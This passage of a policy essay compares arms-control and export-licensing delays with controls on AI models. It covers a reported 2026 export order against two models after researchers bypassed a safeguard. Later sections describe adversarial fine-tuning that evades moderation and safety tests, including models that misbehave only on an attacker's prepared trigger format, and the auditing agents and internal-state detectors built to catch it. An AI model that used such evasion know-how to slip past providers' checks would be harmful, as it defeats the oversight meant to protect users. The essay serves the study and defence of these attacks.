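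Money was therefore a trivial obstacle, but time may have been a larger one. According to EurAsian Times' *Nuclear Showdown*, a bill in the House of Representatives would have started the work a month after the treaty ended and allowed until 2029 to finish, though the first aircraft could be ready much sooner. Russia also had more than a year's notice because Congress debated the work publicly, which a more secretive government would not have done.

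The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) judged that, even without notifications and inspections, the United States and Russia could probably still monitor each other's missiles, launchers and bombers by satellite with fairly high confidence. They would grow less confident about the number of deployed warheads. Private observers can do some of this monitoring too. Scappatura and Tanter's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress strategic bombers* (2024) is a visual guide to identifying which aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, down to individual serial numbers.

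### Warheads kept elsewhere

Another way to slow a nuclear force is to store warheads apart from the missiles or aircraft that would deliver them. To use them, a crew must open the bunker, load the warheads onto vehicles, drive them to the base and mount them. This can take hours or days, and satellites may detect the convoys and extra guards. Separate storage therefore restrains the state that owns the weapons. It also restrains thieves and rogue crews, who would need to gain control of two places.

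The delay depends on the distance, and governments can shorten it. Early US bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, which crews kept separate until it was needed. A declassified study published by the National Security Archive traces the change from those capsules and weapons stored in bunkers to sealed weapons on alert. Storage sites can also be signals. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) listed the renovation of a nuclear storage site in Belarus among the signs that Russia was extending its nuclear forces there.

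### Who holds the code

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a warhead. The warhead will not arm without the right code, and later versions disable themselves after too many wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered such locks in 1962 for US weapons stationed in Europe, some of which were mounted on allied aircraft with few American guards.

The locks restrain a thief, a rogue officer or an ally who takes the weapon. They don't slow the government that holds the codes, and outsiders get no signal when it uses them. Ukraine was an intermediate case because some 1,900 strategic warheads were on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up, but the codes needed to launch them stayed in Moscow. Ukraine's engineers might eventually have bypassed the controls or reused the nuclear material, but the delay gave other governments time to negotiate the weapons' removal, which ended in 1996.

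AI providers are in Moscow's position with respect to the safeguards on their hosted models.

### Two canisters

Binary chemical munitions are also stored in separate parts, mainly for safety. Older chemical shells hold finished nerve agent, which can leak and kill guards. The binary artillery shell that the United States began producing in 1987 used two canisters of much less toxic chemicals. Soldiers would insert the second canister shortly before firing, and the chemicals would mix in flight.

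Storing a nerve agent as two separate components leaves a thief who takes only one without a weapon, but an army that has both can prepare the weapon in minutes. Critics of the binary weapons programme argued that it would make disarmament harder to verify. Finished nerve agent has no ordinary civilian use, and making and storing it requires special precautions that inspectors can look for, but the components might pass as industrial chemicals until they were mixed. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov later gave this objection some support. By his account, the Soviet Union had developed binary versions of its Novichok nerve agents with components that it could disguise as agricultural chemicals.

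An army that stores warheads away from its missiles has to move them before it can use them, and that move is easy to notice. Storing a chemical weapon's two ingredients separately, however, can remove the step that outsiders would notice, because the army no longer has to make or store the finished poison.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, partly closes this gap by treating the key component of a binary weapon as a chemical weapon in its own right. Some of these components have almost no civilian use, so negotiators could put them on the most restricted list and cap the amount a country may hold. Holding more than the cap is a violation whatever the stated purpose, as with the unauthorised uranium mine of 1946. This approach works for the rarer component, but the other canister in the American shell contained mostly a common alcohol, which no treaty could restrict in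 the same way.

### When re-arming becomes a race

On 25 January 1995, Russian early-warning radar detected a scientific rocket launched from off the coast of Norway, and Russian officials had only minutes to judge whether it was an attack and whether to retaliate. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) used the incident to argue that governments should stop keeping missiles constantly ready to fire, which would greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) made the same case, noting that US personnel have three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine.

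De-alerting means adding steps between the decision to launch and the launch. Technicians can lock open a switch that fires the missile's motor, block the silo lid or store the warhead elsewhere. The delay would protect a government from its own mistakes, since a ten-minute false alarm can't cause a launch that takes a day to prepare. A partial precedent dates from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced steps of his own within two weeks.

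Opponents reply that alert weapons discourage a first strike because an attacker cannot expect to destroy them all before some are fired. They also fear a race to re-arm during a crisis. Suppose two governments have each removed the warheads from 400 missiles, and one can refit 40 a day while the other can refit 20. Four days into a crisis, the faster side has 160 missiles ready and the slower side has 80. The faster side's generals may want to strike before the slower side refits the rest. The slower side's leaders know this and have a reason to use their 80 first. Both sides hurry because each can see the other re-arming.

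Supporters of de-alerting answer that submarines hidden at sea would survive such a strike, so a country would gain little by winning the race. This argument is persuasive for the United States, but less so for a country whose submarines are few or easy to track. Visible friction is safest when finishing first brings no decisive advantage. The 1946 panel sought the same condition when it proposed spreading the authority's plants among countries.

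### What carries over to software

The devices differ in what they add and in whom they restrain:

| Device | Delay | What outsiders can see | Record | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured uranium | Months to three years in the 1946 estimate | Large separation plants, but not always compact ones | Fuel accounts | States without enrichment plants |
| Observable differences | Only if the difference is functional | The aircraft, by satellite | Satellite photographs | The owning state |
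| Converted bombers and tubes | Disputed | Some external features; the rest needs inspection | Treaty database and notifications, while they lasted | The owning state |
| Separate storage | Hours to days | Convoys, guards, building work | Only if inspectors track the warheads | The owning state, thieves, rogue crews |
| Coded locks | None for whoever holds the code | Nothing | None for outsiders | Thieves, rogue officers, host countries |
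| Binary munitions | Minutes for a trained crew | Often less than with finished nerve agent | Declarations under the 1997 convention | Thieves of one component |
| De-alerting | Hours to weeks | Work at silos and bases, if watched | Only if the two sides agree on one | The owning state, including its mistaken leaders |

SALT II's presumption carries over well to AI. Copies of a model are identical, so if testers find that one copy can help with a dangerous task, a regulator can treat every copy as capable of it, and retrained versions too until their owners show otherwise. Showing otherwise is harder for a model than for a bomber, because a model has no bomb bay to photograph. The owner would have to show through tests that a capability was missing, and a model that fails a test can sometimes pass it after a little retraining.

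A government can also copy the 1946 rule about mines and ban a step regardless of its purpose, for instance by requiring a licence for certain kinds of retraining. Inspectors would not have to guess at motives, but they would still have to discover the step, and retraining on a private computer is much easier to hide than a mine.

The distinction between strakelets and working parts also applies to AI models. A model trained to refuse a request still has the capability, much as a bolted submarine tube can still hold a missile. Removing the capability would be closer to shrinking the tube. But the 1962 plutonium test is a reason to distrust any estimate of how hard such a change is to undo, because skilled people may find a way around it.

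Other rules depend on the weapons being physical objects. Satellites can count bombers because each one is in one place at a time and can't be copied quickly. Storing warheads separately works because someone has to transport them before use. Controlling the rarer chemical works because its supply is limited. Model weights have none of these properties. Their owner can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to prove that a particular copy is the approved one, but the hash doesn't show how many other copies exist or where they are.

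According to a declassified study released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that runs spy satellites, limits on the quality of weapons are generally harder to verify than limits on their number, which tempts negotiators to restrict what they can verify even when something else matters more. Limits on what an AI may do are limits on quality. The closest AI equivalent to a missile launcher, which inspectors can count, is the specialised chip, so some proposals rely on hardware that can attest to what it is running. Counting chips shows how much computing someone could do, but retraining an existing model takes only a modest number of them.

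## Export licences as a source of delay and records

Export licensing is a closer precedent for AI than arms-control treaties, which mostly cover weapons that governments own. Licensing covers everyday trade in dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, including software and technical know-how. In June 2026 the US government applied it to two AI models that customers were already using.

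A company that wants to sell a sensitive item abroad has to tell its government who the buyer is and what the item is for, then wait while officials check. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

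### A machine tool bound for China

In 1994 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas wanted to sell used machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, to CATIC, a Chinese state-owned aviation company. Such tools can make parts for both military and civilian aircraft. These had made parts for the B-1 bomber, and their stated purpose in China was civilian aircraft, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*.

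A company selling such a machine today begins by classifying it. The government's control list gives each sensitive item a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number. Precision machine tools fall under 2B001, where 2 stands for materials processing and B for production equipment. The code and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence. Exporters usually classify their own goods, so a mistake or a lie at this stage may go unnoticed.

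The buyer may then have to sign a statement of what the machine is for and where it will be installed, and promise not to resell it without permission. A dishonest buyer can sign a false statement, but an inspector can later compare it with what is on the factory floor.

The departments of Defense, Energy and State then help BIS review the application, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the timetable. After BIS takes a first look, the other departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one. The time limits are paused only in a few circumstances, such as while the applicant answers a question. By law, BIS must settle the application within 90 days or refer it to the President.

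Officials can attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the machine to stay at a named factory. US rules still apply after export. An owner who wants to send the machine to a third country, or sometimes to another firm in the same country, may need new permission from the US government. Foreign customs officers have no general duty to enforce American rules, so this requirement works mainly when owners ask for permission. In a case that BIS calls a landmark, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

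Last, US officials visit a small share of buyers. They make some of these end-use checks before shipment and most of them afterwards.

| Step | Delay | Record | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Little, unless the exporter asks BIS for a ruling | The exporter's own file | Very low |
| End-use statement | The time it takes to obtain | A signed purpose and place | Only later, if someone compares it with the facts |
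| Agency review | 62 days on average in 2025 | The application and each department's advice | The best chance before shipment |
| Conditions | Varies with the condition | Terms that an inspector can check | Depends on reports and visits |
| Re-export permission | A second review | A second application | Low if the owner never applies |
| End-use check | None once the goods have arrived | A visit report | Good at the sites visited |

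Export licence review is well timed because officials learn of a sale from the application, before the goods move. But they learn of a planned diversion only if they recognise that the stated purpose is false.

Review times have become harder to predict. BIS presents its 62-day average as well within the 90-day limit and close to the 2024 average of 60 days. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares that average with 38 days in 2023 and cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, despite the limit. The department had lost roughly a fifth of its staff, according to the same letter. Companies in the CSIS survey reported waits far longer than the official average of 38 days, though many sold semiconductor-related goods, which attract closer scrutiny.

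### Six machines in Nanchang

The Commerce Department approved the McDonnell Douglas licences in September 1994, with conditions meant to limit the risk of diversion. According to the House Select Committee that later investigated, officials had accepted the company's assertion that a Chinese airliner project, the Trunkliner, still needed the tools. The company shipped the tools between September 1994 and March 1995.

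In April 1995 McDonnell Douglas told the government that six of the machines were at a factory in Nanchang that made parts for military aircraft and cruise missiles as well as commercial products. Commerce's enforcement office took six months to open an investigation. Its Los Angeles branch asked for a temporary order cutting CATIC off from American exports, but the department declined. Investigators concluded in late 1995 that three Chinese companies had knowingly broken the rules. A criminal investigation was under way when GAO's *Export Controls* appeared in November 1996.

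Neither the review nor the conditions stopped the diversion, and the warning came from the seller. The licences still had some value because they tied the machines to a civilian purpose, so investigators could treat their presence in Nanchang as a violation. But the enforcement office took about as long to open a case as the company had taken to ship all the machines.

Inspectors today would not necessarily do better. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. The other 97 percent could discover a diversion but came too late to prevent the export. Officers also check less than 1 percent of exported items each year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026).

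The auditors examined 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that concerned Russia or Belarus. Inspectors had rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, and they could not complete the other 94, for instance because the company refused or could not be found. Staff were supposed to put the parties to an incomplete check on an internal watch list within days, but they took more than a year in 23 cases and never did it in 15. BIS relies mainly on records, but its own were often incomplete. Of the 157 checks whose files the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the central system, and nobody could find any documents for seven. BIS blamed some of the lapses on a heavy workload after the new sanctions on Russia.

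Checks also need the host country's consent. China allowed none for more than two years, according to a BIS official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). In October 2022, BIS began threatening to move companies onto a much stricter trade blacklist if it could not complete a check within 60 days. Over the following year, it completed more than 130 checks in China. The threat worked because a refused check could now put a company on the stricter list.

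### Purposes, people and publications

Lists of controlled items go out of date, so governments also use catch-all controls. These apply to an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it will serve a forbidden purpose, such as building weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the ban on private uranium mines proposed in 1946, a catch-all control depends on the item's purpose, so it stops few exports when exporters can plausibly claim not to have known that purpose.

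The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for particular exports by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce usually writes to American chip companies about specific Chinese customers, and broader public restrictions often follow.

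Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office can therefore be an export. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. The government has sometimes made exceptions, as in October 2022, when it restricted advanced chips but exempted certain deemed exports to Chinese nationals working in the United States. Officials feared that applying the rule would damage American companies' lead and thought that the companies had their own reasons to guard their secrets, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

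Technology and software already available to the public without restriction are exempt from export licensing. This protects scientists and publishers. Oddly, though, if a government controls model weights, a company may need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign engineer but needs none to post them online for everyone.

### The weights rule that never took effect

The Biden administration wrote that result into the first US control on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule created a new export control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open-source development outside the rule.

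The rule would still have helped against one of the three routes to repurposing, running a copy elsewhere. A company that wanted to move its best model to a foreign data centre would have had to apply for a licence, and officials could have required security measures there, but a thief would not have applied. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the part of an AI system that best fits export law, because they are a definite thing that someone can hand over.

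Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, arguing that it would stifle American innovation. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) calls this an "informal rescission". The decision left the government with no working list entry for any AI model, and so no published threshold for requiring a licence.

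### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an individual licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

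Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone that day, including Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, lost access.

The government's reasons came out indirectly. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, who described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were a last resort.

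Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. The company argued that no provider can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over a flaw of this size would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

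Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every other model the company tested could do the same, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. The company ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing comparable. On 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the evidence. They also asked whether his department had tested competing models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

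Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that a list of approved organisations could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned first, presumably because the government could name everyone who would have it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 reopened to the public the next day.

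As terms of the return, Anthropic agreed to search for weaknesses in its own security, work with officials on later releases and tell them about malicious use, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The company's own list includes giving the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and promptly reporting significant jailbreaks. Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the reported bypass.

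### A recall more than a licence

The order stopped access very quickly. A response within hours can interrupt even a conversion that takes half a day, and no treaty body or licensing committee moves that fast. This speed was possible because Anthropic held the weights and every user depended on its servers.

The licence requirement failed as a source of graduated and predictable delay. The seller of a machine tool can look up a code, read the criteria and count the days to the statutory deadline. Anthropic could do none of this, since there was no threshold to check its models against and no stated test for lifting the order. Access widened from nobody to a short list to everyone, but these stages came out of talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls intense and daily. Commerce restored access by narrowing and then dropping the licence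 requirement, without putting users through the ordinary review.

The order was also poorly targeted because it sorted people by nationality rather than purpose. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept his account while a Canadian defender lost hers. If Anthropic's tests are right, foreign attackers could have found the same vulnerabilities with other models, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public.

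The episode created some records, though of an unusual kind. A machine-tool licence lists the buyer, the place and the purpose. When Fable 5 came back, the government had no such information about its users, but it did have Anthropic's promises to report jailbreaks and misuse. Keeping those promises could shorten detection time in future cases. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* cites a 26 June letter, obtained by the paper, in which Lutnick claimed a right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed.

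Other companies have had to guess at the rules from this one case. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. That amounts to a new delay before release, with no written limit on its length.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's order depended on a reading of export law that no court has tested. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might mean to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

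An export control on the weights would have the firmest legal basis and affect customers least, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. But it would apply to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, some of whom may be the people best able to fix a faulty safeguard.

A control on answers would rest on the legal definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working attack code might qualify, and the user clearly receives it. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any kinds of answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter also didn't identify the controlled items that the models would help anyone build.

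The last claim, that giving access counts as an export, is the broadest and the weakest. Someone who sends a prompt gets text back and never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS also treated the remote use of software as a service outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers that BIS did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law.

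The government's best answer may be distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The government could argue that if enough replies can reproduce a model, giving someone access to it also gives them the technology. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source. The comparison is strong for foreign nationals inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Even for users abroad, the government would have to show that sending a stream of answers amounts to sending the model.

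The two provisions Lutnick cited raise further problems. One concerns military intelligence in named countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to citizens of every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the accompanying consultation process.

Legion LegalTech, a customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, relied on Fable 5 and had Canadian developers working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no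 judge ruled on whether access is an export. Commerce could send the same letter to another company, and that company's lawyers would have no ruling to help them decide whether to comply.

### Licensing what anyone can download

An order like the one in June would not work on a model whose weights are already public, because no company could switch it off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

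Export licences could cover few things that would slow the conversion of a published model. A government can control the specialised chips used to train and run large models, as the United States already does, but retraining a published model takes so few chips that this adds little to conversion time. A government could also regulate companies that host or fine-tune open models for foreign customers, but it would face the unsettled argument about remote access, and anyone with a suitable machine could avoid those companies.

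The remaining point of control is publication. If a developer had to apply for a licence before releasing weights, officials could test the model while one organisation still held every copy. That interval is the only lead time available. A licence requirement would have serious drawbacks. According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of open release, and would do little about domestic misuse.

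Requiring a licence to publish can also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged a rule that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that source code can be speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide it.

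Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, because programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, while nobody can read billions of numbers that way. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study and build on them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way.

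The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short fixed period, go to court promptly to keep a ban in place, and carry the burden of proof. Ordinary export licensing has a 90-day limit, and the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under the Act from the usual judicial review. An office that licensed weights on the *Freedman* model would have to work much faster and defend its reasons before a judge. In June the government and Anthropic needed 18 days to resolve a dispute over a single bypass, with the company's engineers helping and the model already switched off.

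## Checking customers' training jobs on fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning never ships the model, so it sees the training data, can test the finished model before the customer uses it, and can switch it off later. A licensing office, by contrast, can only send someone to inspect a machine tool once it has left the country. Someone who retrains a downloaded model faces none of the provider's checks, so hosted fine-tuning is the most favourable setting for friction. How well the friction works there depends on how well the provider can tell a malicious job from an honest one.

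### From upload to first answer

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer starts a training job by choosing a base model and uploading a file of at least ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer wants. When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including violence, hate and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

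Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes extra checks on the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its cloud. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's training file and rejects it if the harmful content is too severe. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and refuses to deploy it if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a job that Microsoft blocks.

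The whole process is short unless the provider adds a hold. One customer posted a time-stamped log on OpenAI's forum, in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds and finished training in 47 minutes. The safety test then hit internal errors and was still running 41 minutes later, and the job eventually failed. If the test had worked the first time, the customer would probably have had a usable model little more than an hour after starting the job.

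| Stage | What the provider can check | What a hold here achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Who the customer is | No lead time by itself, because nothing has happened yet to detect | False or borrowed identities |
| Upload | The examples, singly and as a set | Stops the job before training | The data may look harmless |
| End of training | The finished model, next to the original | Keeps the model from the customer while someone investigates | The test may not provoke the bad behaviour |
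| Use | Requests and answers | Interrupts misuse that has already begun | The customer keeps the answers already received |
| Revocation | Whether the customer tries again | Ends access at once | The customer keeps the examples and can take them elsewhere |

The customer has no working model until the provider releases it, so the provider decides when the conversion ends. The provider can also revoke access within hours, as Anthropic did with its two models in June.

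Some arrangements that suit honest customers also help attackers. A law firm can use a message naming the failed categories to fix its training data, but an attacker can use it the same way. Free retries also help both. Microsoft's privacy rules involve a similar tradeoff. Its evaluation stores no training data and logs only whether the model was deployable. Those logs are enough to count a customer's failed attempts, but an investigator would need other records to determine whether the customer's third file was a disguised version of the first.

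### When every example looks harmless

A set of training examples can weaken a model's safeguards even when each example looks harmless. The obvious check, reading the examples and rejecting the harmful ones, therefore misses a good deal.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight attacks of this kind from published research and ran the training files through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text. The tool flagged examples in only two files. Both were adapted from a harmless public dataset, and the tool flags about 11 percent of the original dataset too. In one of the two files, only 1 percent of the examples were malicious, and the tool flagged none of them.

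Testing the finished model can also miss malicious tuning. Egler and colleagues gave the tuned models a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and many of the maliciously tuned models appeared fairly safe. These models misbehaved only when a request came in a form that the attacker had prepared. All eight of them had been tuned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and had got past the defences then in place.

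Honest customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that entirely benign examples can erode the safeguards of models trained to follow instructions. A provider that finds weakened safeguards therefore has a reason to hold the model but no proof that the customer meant harm. They also found that a defence that acts before, during or after tuning seldom stops attacks aimed at another stage, which gives providers a reason to check at several points.

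This makes disputes hard to settle. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected a training file as unsafe even though OpenAI's own moderation tool, at a very sensitive setting, flagged none of the entries. The customer may well have been right, but most of the malicious files in the auditing study would have passed the same test, so a clean result doesn't show that the block was a mistake.

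### An auditor that compares two models

Egler and colleagues tested an AI agent that investigated each job as a human examiner might. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, access to the training file, the original model and the tuned model. It could read examples, get a summary of the whole file, compare both models' replies to the same question, run short programs, and adapt the 330 harmful requests to any pattern it noticed in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would flag every job at or above a chosen score.

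The researchers chose Sonnet over the larger Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material, and an auditor has to make dangerous requests to test whether a model complies.

The test set had 13 tuned models. Eight were malicious, one for each attack. The other five were benign but chosen to be difficult cases, including one trained on Kashmiri text and one trained on flawed computer code for teaching. The agent audited every model 20 times with each combination of tools, and the study covers more than 1,400 audits. With all the tools, the agent caught 56.2 percent of malicious jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It caught every attack at least some of the time, but did worst on the one whose training data showed no visible sign of harm.

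| Tools | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training file and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits and a chief auditor, with training file and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% |

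The agent gained most from reading the file and then testing the model in the way the file suggested. More tools didn't always help, because an auditor with more tools also finds faults in benign models. The agent got one benign model to list ways to destroy property, and it marked down another, trained on protein data, because it mistook the data for false medical information. Some of these alarms were false only in that the customer had meant no harm.

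The 1 percent false-alarm rate rests on little evidence. It represents one false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of five benign models. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent, even before accounting for the small number of models. Making the threshold strict enough to remove the single false alarm also cut the all-tools agent's detection rate from 56.2 to 6.2 percent.

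The design in the last row of the table may be more practical. Ten agents audited each job separately, and an eleventh, which read their reports and could also review their transcripts, gave the final score. In the test, this caught nearly half the malicious jobs with no false alarms. A single audit with the same two tools takes several minutes and costs about $1, so the group version would cost somewhat more than $10. That is about a tenth of the cost of the average training job in the study, which was $120.

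The authors accept that attackers could still often get past the auditing agent. They expect some attackers to write data that the agent can't interpret, or that misleads it about what it is looking at. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but some real attackers would be more motivated. The agent can also improve, since a provider today could use a much stronger model than Sonnet 4. Nobody has shown whether attackers or auditors gain more from better models.

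### Looking inside the model

A customer sees only a model's answers, but the provider can also see the numbers the model computes to produce them. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses these internal states to look for harmful training before it affects the answers.

The method runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original model and the tuned one, and records each model's internal state at a middle layer. It subtracts one state from the other to find what training changed. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, splits the difference into features, and the method discards those that mostly reflect writing style. The score for each prompt is the squared size of what remains. If the average score is far above that of an honestly tuned model, the provider raises an alarm. The method doesn't require examples of harmful behaviour or any text generated by the model.

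Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into honest medical training data in various proportions. On the main test model, CANARY's score separated contaminated from clean versions almost perfectly even when only 1 percent of the examples were harmful. Its AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A comparison method that looked for harm in the model's answers found nothing until contamination reached 7.5 percent.

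The tests behind this result were very different from those behind the 56 percent figure, so the two can't be compared directly. The main model had half a billion weights and the largest about two billion, but many commercial models are much larger. Parekh names models of 70 billion weights or more as the most important untested case. The harmful data was all of one kind, so the result doesn't show that CANARY would catch the eight attacks in the auditing study. The paper's abstract reports the perfect score for four model designs, but one of them scored only about 0.82 at 5 percent contamination.

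That weaker result may be a better guide to commercial use than the perfect one. The model's honest versions had much more varied scores, which made a harmful one harder to pick out. A provider's customers train models on contracts, Kashmiri, protein data and much else, so the scores of their honest versions would probably vary widely too.

Detection also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when training changed only a small add-on to the model, a method that takes little compute and that many developers use. Parekh argues that an attacker limited to such a small change could do less lasting harm. This is plausible, but confirming it would require directly testing how harmful those models were. CANARY also needs a trustworthy copy of the original model, which the provider already has but someone auditing a model downloaded from a stranger may struggle to get.

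### Ten malicious jobs among 10,000

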